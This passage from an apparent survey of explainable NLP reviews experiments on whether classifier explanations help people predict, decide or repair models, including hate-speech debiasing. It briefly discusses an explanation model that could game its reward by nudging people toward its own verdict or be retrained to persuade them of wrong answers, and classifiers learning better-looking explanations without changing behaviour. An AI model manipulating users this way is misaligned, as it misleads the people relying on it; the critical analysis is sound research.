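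With the real names visible, explanation quality hardly seemed to matter. One method described the classifier's concept for dentists with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the label. Both led to the same average score, 0.712, on a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explanations helped more with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues tested models of up to 15 billion parameters without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might make better use of explanations.

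The result also depends on the simulator. GPT-4's explanations raised accuracy by two points for the 28 volunteers in Hong and Roth's experiment. When two language models were tested on a larger set of questions and explanations, accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger one, which had less room to improve. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that training a model to explain its own behaviour helped weak simulators and misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident predictions that were often wrong.

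Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples, but a language model predicting the classifier's output has all the examples in its prompt. An explanation that is too long or complicated for a person to remember could therefore still score well when tested with a language model.

Poché and colleagues recommend including many of the classifier's mistakes, using several simulators, and comparing every method with a sham explanation that reveals only the labels. These precautions would make the scores more informative about the explanations but would not show that the same explanations help people. The ConSim paper acknowledges that there is no proof people would rank the methods in the same order.

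## Can people decide better? Deceptive hotel reviews and product reviews

Most people who see an explanation also see the classifier's label and have to decide whether to accept it. Experiments on decisions therefore measure how often people reach the correct answer, rather than how well they can predict the classifier's output.

### Heatmaps on fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They used 800 TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fakes written by crowdworkers. The classifier, a linear model that adds up a weight for each word, was right on 87% of the 320 test reviews. Each of the nine conditions had 80 crowdworkers, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

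Some groups saw an explanation but no label. A heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights, without showing which label each word supported. Another group saw two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. These explanations helped only slightly or not at all. One participant looked for "My" and "I" because a practice example had highlighted them in a fake review. Lai and Tan suspect that the highlights might have been useless without the practice examples.

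The label itself made a much bigger difference:

| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Label and a sentence giving the classifier's accuracy as about 87% | 74.6% |

Anyone who accepted every label would have scored about 87%, so the easiest way to improve was to trust the classifier more. People with heatmaps accepted 78.7% of its labels. If they had accepted that share at random, their expected accuracy would have been:

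0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.712

Their real accuracy was only about one point higher. The heatmaps made people accept more labels, but there is little sign that people could tell right labels from wrong ones. Lai and Tan compared five conditions with labels. In all five, people accepted correct labels more often than incorrect ones, but the difference was significant in only two, which did not include the real heatmap condition.

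People also trusted the classifier more for poor reasons. In a further experiment, Lai and Tan told participants that it was about 50% accurate, which would make it no better than a coin toss. These participants still accepted its labels more often than those who saw no accuracy figure. Adding that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" lowered acceptance to about the same level as showing no figure.

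### An AI no better than its users

An experiment like this cannot easily show that explanations help people catch mistakes, because people would do best by always accepting the AI's answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) therefore used an AI about as accurate as its users. They looked for complementary performance, where a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone.

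The study had 1,626 participants and three tasks, two of which were judging the sentiment of beer reviews and of book reviews. For each of these two tasks, Bansal and colleagues chose 50 unambiguous reviews on which a RoBERTa classifier was right 84% of the time. In pilot studies, people working without the classifier scored 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews. Each condition had about 100 participants, who learned after every review whether they had been right. They earned extra money for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by always copying the classifier.

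Every assisted group saw the AI's label and its confidence. One group saw nothing else. The other groups also saw highlights, mostly from LIME:

- words that supported the predicted label;
- words for both labels, in two colours;
- words for both labels if the AI's confidence was below about 89%, and otherwise only words for the predicted label;
- phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand, following the same confidence rule.

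On beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's predicted label and confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than the AI alone or unassisted people in the main study, who were right 82% of the time. When people also saw highlights for the predicted label, their accuracy was 88%. No kind of highlight significantly improved on confidence alone for either set of reviews. Written explanations made no significant difference on the remaining task, law-school admission questions.

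Highlights for the predicted label made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. On beer reviews and the law-school questions, accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. These changes can cancel out in the average. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, so a rise of 2 points on those would offset a fall of about 10 points on the other eight. A platform that employs people specifically to catch the classifier's mistakes would then be worse off, even though overall accuracy would not change.

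Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights for the predicted label were about 5 points more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious, so people learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants on this task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews.

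Showing participants the case for each label when the AI was unsure made them agree with it less often in those cases. But doubting the AI only helps people who can then find the right answer, and participants' accuracy did not improve significantly.

### What an ideal reader would gain

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed both experiments using decision theory. They start with an ideal reasoner who knows how often each possible text is fake and always makes the best decision given what it knows. An explanation adds nothing for this reasoner:

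P(fake | review, label, highlights) = P(fake | review, label)

A program computes the highlights from the review and the classifier's label, so two identical reviews with the same label get the same highlights. The highlights therefore add no information about whether a review is fake beyond what the review and label already provide. Random variation, like that in LIME's sampling, doesn't add any either, because it is unrelated to whether the review is fake. Even the label is redundant if the reasoner has all the text that the classifier used.

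Real readers fall far short of this ideal, as the 51.1% accuracy on hotel reviews shows, so an explanation can still help them use information they already have. The result also does not apply to explanations that add outside facts, such as a speaker's record of false statements.

Guo and colleagues define three values for measuring what an explanation could do and what it does. In this invented example, half of the reviews are fake:

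| Who decides, and with what | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner without the review | 0.50 |
| Ideal reasoner with the review | 0.90 |
| Ideal reasoner with only people's unexplained decisions | 0.60 |
| People without the explanation | 0.60 |
| People with the explanation | 0.68 |

The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain by using the text perfectly, here 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain missing from people's existing decisions, here 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The behavioural value is what people gain from the explanation, here 0.68 − 0.60 = 0.08, or about a quarter of the 0.30 they were missing.

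The third row of the table uses an ideal reasoner because decisions can contain information even when they are wrong. If people were right only 30% of the time, the reasoner would reverse every decision and score 0.70.

The theoretic and human-complementary values do not depend on which explanation people see, so researchers can estimate them before testing an explanation. If both are small, no explanation is likely to help much. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues also calculate how well the reasoner would do given only the explanation, without the text.

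These values are hard to estimate for real texts because almost every review is unique, so a reasoner who had memorized the dataset would appear perfect. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar reviews and estimate the share of fakes in each group. They warn that the resulting maximum may not hold for people who saw the original texts, as participants in both experiments did. The theoretic values are best read as rough estimates.

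### Why random highlights helped

The reanalysis gives these behavioural values for fake hotel reviews, compared with showing the label alone:

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Two similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

For sentiment, all eight values were between −0.02 and +0.01. The lowest was for beer reviews with highlights for both labels, and its interval was entirely below zero.

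The framework offers an explanation for the difference between the tasks. On hotel reviews, people's decisions without explanations contained only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left much to gain. On sentiment, the explanations contained almost nothing that was missing from people's own decisions. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the failure on sentiment. They may be right, but they already knew both results and had only two tasks. Making the prediction before the experiment would be a better test.

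The random heatmap highlighted words that had nothing to do with the classifier's weights, yet it produced 70% of the real heatmap's gain. Most of the improvement therefore did not require the explanation to be faithful or even meaningful. The choice of words did matter somewhat, since Lai and Tan found that people accepted 78.7% of labels with real highlights and 73.4% with random ones, a significant difference.

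Greater acceptance of the classifier's labels can account for much of the gain. If people accept labels whether or not they are right, raising acceptance by 10 points adds 7.4 points to their accuracy when the classifier is 87% accurate. The same increase would lower their accuracy by 2 points if the classifier were right only 40% of the time. Closer reading may also have contributed, since people with random highlights accepted correct labels significantly more often than incorrect ones.

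The behavioural value does not show which of these causes is responsible. An experiment needs a group that sees random highlights, for the same reason that tests of simulatability need sham explanations. It also needs to report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect labels.

### An audit for toxic training data

Guo and colleagues also applied their framework to deciding whether a model had been trained on toxic comments. They trained two text-generating models, one on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments. An auditor saw a prompt and one model's continuation, and had to decide which kind of model had written it. The explanations described the most important features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that finds concepts in a model's activations.

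| Features shown | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.04 |

An ideal reasoner would get nearly all the useful information from the first three features. The auditor's accuracy kept rising after that but stayed well below the ideal reasoner's. Guo and colleagues conclude that training might help people use the features better.

However, the auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, rather than a person. Qwen had also written the descriptions of the features, and it may find them easier to use than a person would. Only the version with features told Qwen that it was a security analyst, so the instructions changed along with the explanation. The experiment shows that the framework can be applied to an audit, but the gains of 2 to 4 points are not evidence about human auditors.

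### Does a useful explanation have to be checkable?

Accepting every label from an 87% accurate classifier is a sensible strategy for a person who would score 51% on hotel reviews without help. But it also means accepting every mistake, so the person can never be more accurate than the classifier. To do better, people need some way to recognize its mistakes.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations lead to complementary performance only if they let people verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI claims that a route to the exit exists, a person without help has to solve the maze to check. If the AI draws the route, anyone can check it in seconds. A person can then accept the routes that work and solve the remaining mazes alone, which helps even if the AI is often wrong. The check can confirm the AI's claim but not refute it, because a faulty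 route does not prove that no route exists.

In another of their examples, an AI is right about only 10% of images, but its explanations let a person recognize every correct answer. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would then reach:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Highlighting text can help people verify an AI's answer in some tasks but not others. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source can confirm where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted praise can't confirm that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability. For example, an explanation that shows a route through a maze is just as useful if the AI found the route in some other way.

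Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. All five results with checkable explanations showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed to those three, because people did as well with just the AI's answer and confidence. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

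Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can help without revealing the answer. It might help people use their own information, for example by warning them that the model is unreliable. The hotel review results give some support to this. The sentence about the classifier's accuracy was the same for every review and did not verify any of them, but it raised people's accuracy by 12.7 points, more than any explanation did.

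That result does not refute Fok and Weld, because their claim is about doing better than either the person or the AI alone. Even the best group in Lai and Tan's experiment scored about 12 points below the classifier. The two positions are also closer than the dispute suggests. An ideal reasoner gains nothing from being shown the route, since a program computes it from the maze, but the route saves a real person a long search. Fok and Weld's condition seems too strict as a rule for all useful explanations, but about right as advice for anyone who wants people to catch an AI's mistakes on individual texts.

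An added explanation may not help even when people can check the evidence. In the fact-checking user study, people could open the source documents, and written explanations made no significant difference to their use of the AI's verdicts.

### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, reported in 74 papers. The experiments produced 370 effect sizes, since one experiment can test several conditions or measure performance in several ways. Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe the 370 effect sizes as studies.

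The analysis uses Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On images of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when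 to trust the AI.

The result for explanations is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares experiments that also differ in their tasks and participants. It also averages over every format, which could easily hide the benefit of a useful one.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is an update that covers newer experiments with generative AI. AI agents found and analysed 420 papers, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, from the 171 effect sizes that allowed this comparison). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002).

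Vaccaro and colleagues treat this link as exploratory, because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. The finding also would not show that explanations help people catch mistakes. If an explanation only makes people accept advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are, they will still do better than they would alone, as they did with random highlights.

### Explanations trained on human decisions

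A model can learn to write explanations that help people make better decisions. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Shu, Guo and colleagues tried this on the task of telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The human texts were Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release, and GPT-5.4 wrote an AI version of each from a summary.

The method has four main steps:

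1. Language models write short lists of things to look for in each text, without stating a verdict.
2. People read a text and its list, then decide who wrote the text. Shu and colleagues collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers.
3. A small network, the simulator, learns to predict how people will decide when they see a particular text and explanation.
4. Qwen 3.6, a language model, writes eight explanations for each new text and learns to favour those that the simulator predicts will lead people to the right answer.

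The reward for an explanation is the logarithm of the predicted probability of a correct decision. If that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward rises by 0.18. Training also penalizes long explanations and large departures from the original model.

With the original explanations, people were right only 51.3% of the time. They recognized 61.2% of the human texts but only 41.2% of the AI texts, and the explanations tended to list signs of human writing whether a human or an AI had written the text. Given two explanations of the same text, the simulator picked the one that had worked better only 64.1% of the time, with half credit for ties.

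Shu and colleagues then tested the trained explanations on people in a randomized experiment. Participants' accuracy was an estimated 63.8%, 8 to 13 points higher than with alternatives such as explanations trained to match human preferences or to improve the model's own accuracy. On a second task, identifying a politician's party from a speech, accuracy was 61.7%, more than 10 points higher than with ordinary prompted explanations.

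One of the alternatives used the same method but replaced the volunteers' decisions with about 21,000 decisions by a language model imitating people. Its explanations were at least 8 points less effective. This is a good reason to be cautious about the toxicity audit, where a language model also replaced people.

This is the clearest evidence so far that training can make explanations more useful for decisions about text. But the reward doesn't require the listed signs to be real, or to be the ones the model relies on. A list of signs of AI writing also implies a verdict even if it never states one, so the model could get a high reward by detecting AI texts itself and nudging people towards its answer. If someone changed the target, the same training could also teach the model to persuade people of a wrong answer.

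### The same scores as highlights, a chart or text

People may overlook even a good explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) presented importance scores as highlights in a table, as a bar chart and as a written description. The 283 participants in their analysis, some of whom saw no explanation, predicted whether university students would drop out, using tables of grades and personal details rather than texts. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice.

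The explanation's format strongly affected how long people took to make their final choice. Compared with no explanation, highlights multiplied the time by 1.9, the bar chart by 3.2 and the written description by 4.0. People took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on this stage.

In one of the explanations, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Among participants who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The AI had agreed with their first choice in each of these cases, so they had little reason to read on.

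Accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the AI's suggestion, close to the AI's own 73%. Those who took less than two seconds over the final choice were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than twenty. People are likely to take longer over difficult cases and suggestions they disagree with, so slow reading probably didn't cause the mistakes.

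## Repairing a hate speech classifier, and what makes an explanation actionable

Overruling a classifier corrects one decision but doesn't stop it from repeating the mistake. A developer who finds the cause can retrain the model. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tried this with classifiers that flagged harmless posts for containing words such as "gay", "black" or "Muslim". In one case, a BERT classifier labelled a New York Times sentence as hate speech. The sentence said that many Africans feared ethnic hatred that was "black against black".

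The mistake comes from the training data. On sites with a lot of hate speech, posts that name a group are often hostile to it, so the name alone helps predict the label there, though not in a newspaper.

### Masking a word while changing its neighbours

To measure how much a classifier relies on one word, Kennedy and colleagues used sampling and occlusion (SOC), a method from Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*. Ordinary masking measures a word's effect in one particular sentence. In a phrase like "not interesting", masking "interesting" makes the text less negative, so the word gets a negative score. SOC changes the neighbouring words first:

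1. A language model replaces the words around the chosen word or phrase, and the rest of the text stays the same.
2. The classifier scores this new version with the phrase in place and again with padding tokens instead.
3. The program repeats this for several sets of neighbours and averages the differences.

SOC score = average over sampled neighbours of [s(text) − s(text with the phrase masked)]

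Here s is the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate". Suppose we want the score of "Muslim" in "My Muslim neighbour cooked dinner". The numbers are invented:

| Sampled version | With "Muslim" | With it masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Muslim teacher cooked dinner | 0.9 | −1.1 | 2.0 |
| A Muslim friend cooked dinner | 0.4 | −1.2 | 1.6 |
| Two Muslim students cooked dinner | 0.7 | −0.8 | 1.5 |

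The SOC score is 1.7. The classifier treats the word as evidence of hate whoever is cooking.

The score that Jin and colleagues call context-independent is an average over likely contexts. They trained the language model on the classifier's training texts, so if many of those texts are abusive, some of the sampled neighbouring words could be abusive too. Contextual decomposition is also meant to isolate a phrase's own contribution, but Jin and colleagues show that its scores still depend on the other words in the sentence.

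They compared each method's scores for phrases in film reviews with human sentiment labels. For BERT, SOC's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the labels, compared with 0.41 for ordinary masking and 0.31 for contextual decomposition. Giving the classifier only the phrase, much as HEDGE does, produced a correlation of 0.49. Like earlier tests against human labels, this one mostly measures plausibility.

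### From a list of words to a penalty

To look for the bias, Kennedy and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and picked 25 identity words from those with the largest weights. They also averaged SOC scores over the test posts to find which words most affected BERT's predictions. The top 20 included "muslim", "mexican" and "homosexuality" alongside slurs. The list also included "nitrous" and "niro", perhaps because BERT splits rare words into pieces and these two begin like a slur.

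The obvious remedy is to delete the identity words from every text before training and testing. Kennedy and colleagues tried this, and also a penalty that leaves the words in place:

total loss = classification loss + α × sum over the identity words in a text of (SOC score)²

With a score of 1.7, "Muslim" adds 2.89α to the loss. Halving the score quarters the penalty, so training concentrates on the words with the largest scores. A third version used the same penalty with ordinary masking scores.

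Kennedy and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on 24,353 Gab posts, of which 2,027 were hateful, and another on 7,896 sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, with a shorter list of 10 identity words. To test them on news text, they collected New York Times articles containing the words on each list, 12,500 for the Gab classifiers and 5,000 for the Stormfront classifiers. They assumed that the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations, so they counted every flagged article as a false positive. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

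| Method | Gab F1 | Gab recall | News flagged, Gab training | Stormfront F1 | News flagged, Stormfront training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 66.8 | 22.2% | 55.4 | 7.7% |
| Identity words deleted | 63.4 | 60.1 | 10.2% | 54.6 | 7.5% |
| Masking penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 69.7 | 10.6% | 53.8 | 4.6% |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 16.8% | 55.6 | 6.1% |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 9.9% | 55.0 | 4.6% |

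The stronger SOC penalty more than halved the Gab classifier's false positives on news. Deleting the group names did about as well there, but the classifier missed more hate speech, with recall falling from 66.8% to 60.1%. An insult may count as hate speech only because of the group it is aimed at, and deleting the group's name removes that information from the classifier's input.

Kennedy and colleagues report that the penalty maintained or improved accuracy on posts from Gab, the site the classifier was trained on. The lighter penalty raised F1 on Gab, but by less than the ordinary variation between runs. The stronger penalty lowered it slightly, because precision fell from 69.9% to 64.3%. Judging from these averages, the ordinary classifier flagged roughly 107 of the 1,214 harmless Gab test posts, and the stronger penalty raised that to about 143. The repair therefore greatly reduced false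 alarms in newspapers but somewhat increased them on Gab.

### Explanation, list or penalty?

This repair worked without anyone having to read an explanation. Kennedy and colleagues display SOC scores as phrase trees, which show individual mistakes before and after training, but the penalty uses only the scores of single words. The 25 words came from the linear classifier, and researchers already knew that hate speech classifiers overreact to words like "gay". SOC mainly measured each word's importance so that training could adjust it.

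Much of the improvement came from the list itself. Deleting the listed words, without using any explanations, reduced the Gab classifier's false positives on news from 22.2% to 10.2%. Deletion barely helped the Stormfront classifier, but every version of the penalty improved it. The penalty also had the advantage of preserving the classifier's recall.

It is less clear whether SOC was worth using instead of ordinary masking. The stronger SOC penalty had an F1 on Gab 2.5 points higher than the masking penalty, with similar false positives on news, but ten runs are barely enough to distinguish that difference from chance. One possible reason for the difference is that masking credits a word with its entire interaction with its neighbours, as in the "never fails" example, so penalising that score also discourages the classifier from learning that an insult combined with a group's name is hateful.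 SOC averages much of that interaction away. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the SOC penalty detected hate speech better than deleting the words did, but they do not apply the argument to ordinary masking, which they tried at only one strength. Compared with ordinary training, training took almost four times as long with SOC and about two and a half times as long with masking.

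A comparison with a penalty on 25 random words would have helped too, as would one with swapping identity words in the training data ("gay" for "straight", for example), which needs a list but no explanation. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, later compared penalties on word scores with several standard remedies, including swapping. They measured unfairness to individuals by replacing the group named in a comment and recording how far the predicted probability moved:

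unfairness = |P(label | original comment) − average P(label | comment about another group)|

For BERT on comments mentioning race, swapping reduced unfairness to individuals from 3.2 to 0.5 percentage points, but the gap between black and white people in the share of toxic comments missed grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points. A penalty based on Integrated Gradients cut the gap in missed comments from 8.9 to 2.1 points but reduced unfairness to individuals only from 3.6 to 3.0. It also widened the gap in false positives, the problem Kennedy and colleagues set out to fix, from 1.0 to 3.3 points.

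Other penalties in the study had different strengths. Combining a penalty with a standard remedy reduced unfairness to individuals further, in some cases almost to zero. But Wang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of these combinations, and a classifier that gave every comment the same label would also score zero for unfairness.

The list does not have to be complete. The penalty worked almost as well when Wang and colleagues replaced their list of 222 gendered words per gender with a few pronouns. But a list of gendered words does not cover religion. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) gives the example "As a Muslim woman, I agree", which a classifier could flag because of either "Muslim" or "woman". Its method trains BERT to spread its attention over more of the sentence, and needs no list. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it reduced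 unfairness to individuals in only 17% of cases on one dataset and 50% on another.

### Has the classifier changed, or only its score?

A network penalized for its explanations could learn to produce better-looking ones without changing how it classifies. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) found this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, where they trained sentiment classifiers to give high scores to words that people had marked as evidence. When they trained on the top layer's attention weights, agreement between those weights and the human marks rose from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100, but scores from most other explanation methods hardly changed. The network had apparently adjusted its last layer and kept using the other words in earlier layers.

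These classifiers did slightly better on unfamiliar kinds of reviews, but apparently not because they relied more on the marked words. When Ferreira and colleagues forced deeper changes by requiring close agreement on scores that reflect the whole network, accuracy on unfamiliar reviews fell.

This is a reason to discount one of Kennedy and colleagues' results, a change in word rankings that they take as a sign that the classifier had learned from context. After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of important words and "infection" rose 2,556. But the ranking uses SOC, the score that training had pushed down. "Stayed" also rose 5,606 places, and that word is hard to see as a sign of hate. The result on news articles is much better evidence because it depends only on the labels the classifier gives. SOC should also be harder to manipulate than attention weights,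 since it measures changes in the classifier's output.

Wang and colleagues tested this risk by training BERT with various penalties and checking whether the scores of identity words still revealed unfair predictions. Masking scores mostly did, but attention weights became much less informative, especially when the penalty was also based on attention.

### Switching off features by hand

In Kennedy and colleagues' repair, people chose the words, and training then adjusted the classifier. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) gave people a more direct role with FIND (Feature Investigation and Disabling), which explains the parts of a classifier instead of its predictions and lets people switch parts off.

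The classifiers were small CNNs with 30 features, each responding to short phrases. FIND shows a feature as a word cloud of the phrases that activate it most, such as "love my" and "loves his". Ten crowdworkers look at each cloud and choose the label it fits. If the majority's choice differs from the label the feature supports in the classifier, FIND disables the feature by setting its weights to zero, then retrains the final layer.

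One classifier labeled people as surgeons or nurses based on short biographies. It often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. Disabling about 11 features based on the crowdworkers' votes reduced a measure of the gender difference in false positives from 0.250 to 0.163 and the equivalent measure for false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149.

On a classifier for abusive posts, the same procedure made the gender bias worse. Some features responded to phrases like "these girls are terrible", which contain both abuse and a gendered word. The workers correctly judged these phrases abusive, so the features stayed. The researchers then had one annotator disable every feature whose main phrases involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced most of the bias measures but lowered F1 by about 4% on the original dataset and 1% on another.

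A program with a list of gendered words could apply the annotator's rule, so the list again seems to have mattered more than what people understood from the explanation. People contributed more when nobody knew the fault in advance. For the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, the clouds showed that the classifier was using people's names, such as "Keith" and "Gregg", as signs of atheism. Disabling about 14 features lowered F1 on newsgroup posts from 0.853 to 0.828 but raised it on ordinary web pages about religion from 0.731 to 0.799.

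FIND would be laborious to use on a larger model. BERT-base has 768 features before its final layer, and a feature that responds to several patterns may help with one and hurt with another.

More recently, Wang and colleagues tested whether people can at least spot biased predictions from word scores. Six annotators looked at explanations of 48 predictions about comments mentioning race and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The correlation between their ratings and measured unfairness was 0.43 with masking scores that showed only the size of each word's effect, but only 0.12 with the format they found easiest to interpret. The study was small, and nobody used the ratings to change the classifier.

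### How concrete, and how well tested?

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging research on explanations by the actions it makes possible outside the field. It uses two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a vague hope that it "could inform safety research" to instructions with implementation details. Validation is how well someone has tested whether the action helps.

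Kennedy and colleagues' repair ranks near the top of the scale for concreteness because it gives a developer a formula, a word list, two penalty strengths and an estimate of the training time. It also ranks fairly high on validation because the main results measure classification errors rather than the quality of an explanation.

The repair does less well on Orgad and colleagues' other conditions. They want explanation methods compared with the ordinary methods a developer would otherwise use, because researchers too often compare explanation methods only with each other. Kennedy and colleagues included one such ordinary method, deleting the words. Orgad and colleagues also ask whether the benefit carries over to other settings. The stronger penalty lowered the Gab classifier's F1 on Stormfront from 42.8 to 39.2, but the Stormfront classifier's F1 on Gab rose from 53.8 to 56.8. A repair should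 also leave other behaviour intact, and the extra false alarms on Gab suggest this one may not have. No platform used the repaired classifier, so its effect on moderators and the people they moderate is unknown.

FIND is equally concrete, but its validation is more mixed because the crowdworkers' votes made one of the two biased classifiers worse.

Orgad and colleagues count an explanation as actionable only if it leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made. People did not need SOC to decide to do something about identity words, since the bias was already known and a linear classifier supplied the list. The penalty did need some importance score to reduce, so it passes this test, but only as a technique. The names in the newsgroup classifier are a better example, because people learned something from them that they could act on.

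### Four readers of one flagged post

Orgad and colleagues also ask who is supposed to act. They list developers, engineers who deploy models, domain experts, end users, and policymakers and auditors, each needing a different kind of output. Both repairs were for developers. For other people, the information that would help is often not in the explanation at all. Suppose a classifier flags "As a Muslim woman, I agree":

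| Reader | Decision | Useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to retrain the classifier | Its errors on many posts with the same words, and where the training data came from |
| Moderator | Whether to publish the post | The conversation around it, the platform's rules, and how often similar flags are wrong |
| Author | Whether to reword the post or appeal | An edit that would pass, whom to contact, and how soon they will reply |
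| School counsellor | Whether to speak to a pupil who wrote it | What colleagues know about the pupil, and who built the classifier and for what purpose |

Highlighting "Muslim" would give the developer a useful clue, but the moderator can already see that the post is harmless. Suggested edits can help authors reword their comments, but here the classifier may only accept an edit that removes the author's religion, so the address for appeals would help the author more. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a single prediction can't provide that address, because the address isn't in the text or the network.

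Mansi and colleagues found similar needs among professionals. They interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers, for an average of 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined using an AI system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers one that places students in courses. Each saw a mock screen, described what they would do and explained what information they would want. The researchers sorted this information into 12 categories under four themes:

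| Theme | Categories of information |
|---|---|
| The model's output | How the person's data led to it; what other data would have produced |
| How the system was made | Technical details and accuracy; the makers' assumptions; data sources |
| The user's surroundings | Outside references; qualifications of makers and users; other users' experiences; relationships with other users |
| Accountability | How to get help; consequences for the user; consequences for others |

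Explanations of single predictions usually provide only the first two categories, using word scores and concepts for the first and counterfactual edits for the second. The other ten require documents, people or records from outside the prediction. Information about how to get help was linked to more actions outside the system than any other category, and participants cared how quickly help would arrive. One doctor suggested 20 minutes for a medical question. A teacher said waiting a semester for a correction would destroy their faith in the system.

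Accuracy figures alone were not enough. One teacher, told that a system was 95% accurate, asked what would happen to the other 5% of students and whether they would know how to get the mistake corrected.

### Sixty actions on an imagined screen

Of the 60 actions in the catalogue, 13 use the AI system, such as correcting its data, and 17 take place outside it, such as consulting a colleague. The other 30 are "mental state actions", which include changing a decision, understanding the algorithm, setting expectations and having feelings about the system. Mental state actions came up 2,190 times in the interviews, compared with 270 for actions outside the system and 200 for actions within it.

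Mansi and colleagues reasonably argue that mental actions matter because they shape what people do next, but counting them makes the standard much easier to meet. One doctor said that seeing the model's variables would make them trust it more. If that counts as an action, a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer is actionable too. The stricter definition, which requires an explanation to change a concrete decision, would exclude many of the 2,190.

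The counts also partly reflect the mock screen. Outside references were the most frequently mentioned category, and many participants relied heavily on the screen's search bar, which linked to research papers and teaching standards. The screen also had buttons for actions such as requesting an audit. A different screen might well have produced a different ranking, particularly with only 14 participants. None of them was a patient or a student, or was judging a text classifier.

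Interviews like these are good at revealing needs that developers have overlooked, but they cannot show whether a busy doctor would open the references. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, most people missed an instruction hidden in the explanation. Mansi and colleagues call their study formative. They plan a test of the catalogue for a system that helps welfare workers identify children at risk, but they did not run it. The test would require giving all the workers the same system but only some of them the extra information, then comparing whom the two groups consulted and which cases they investigated.
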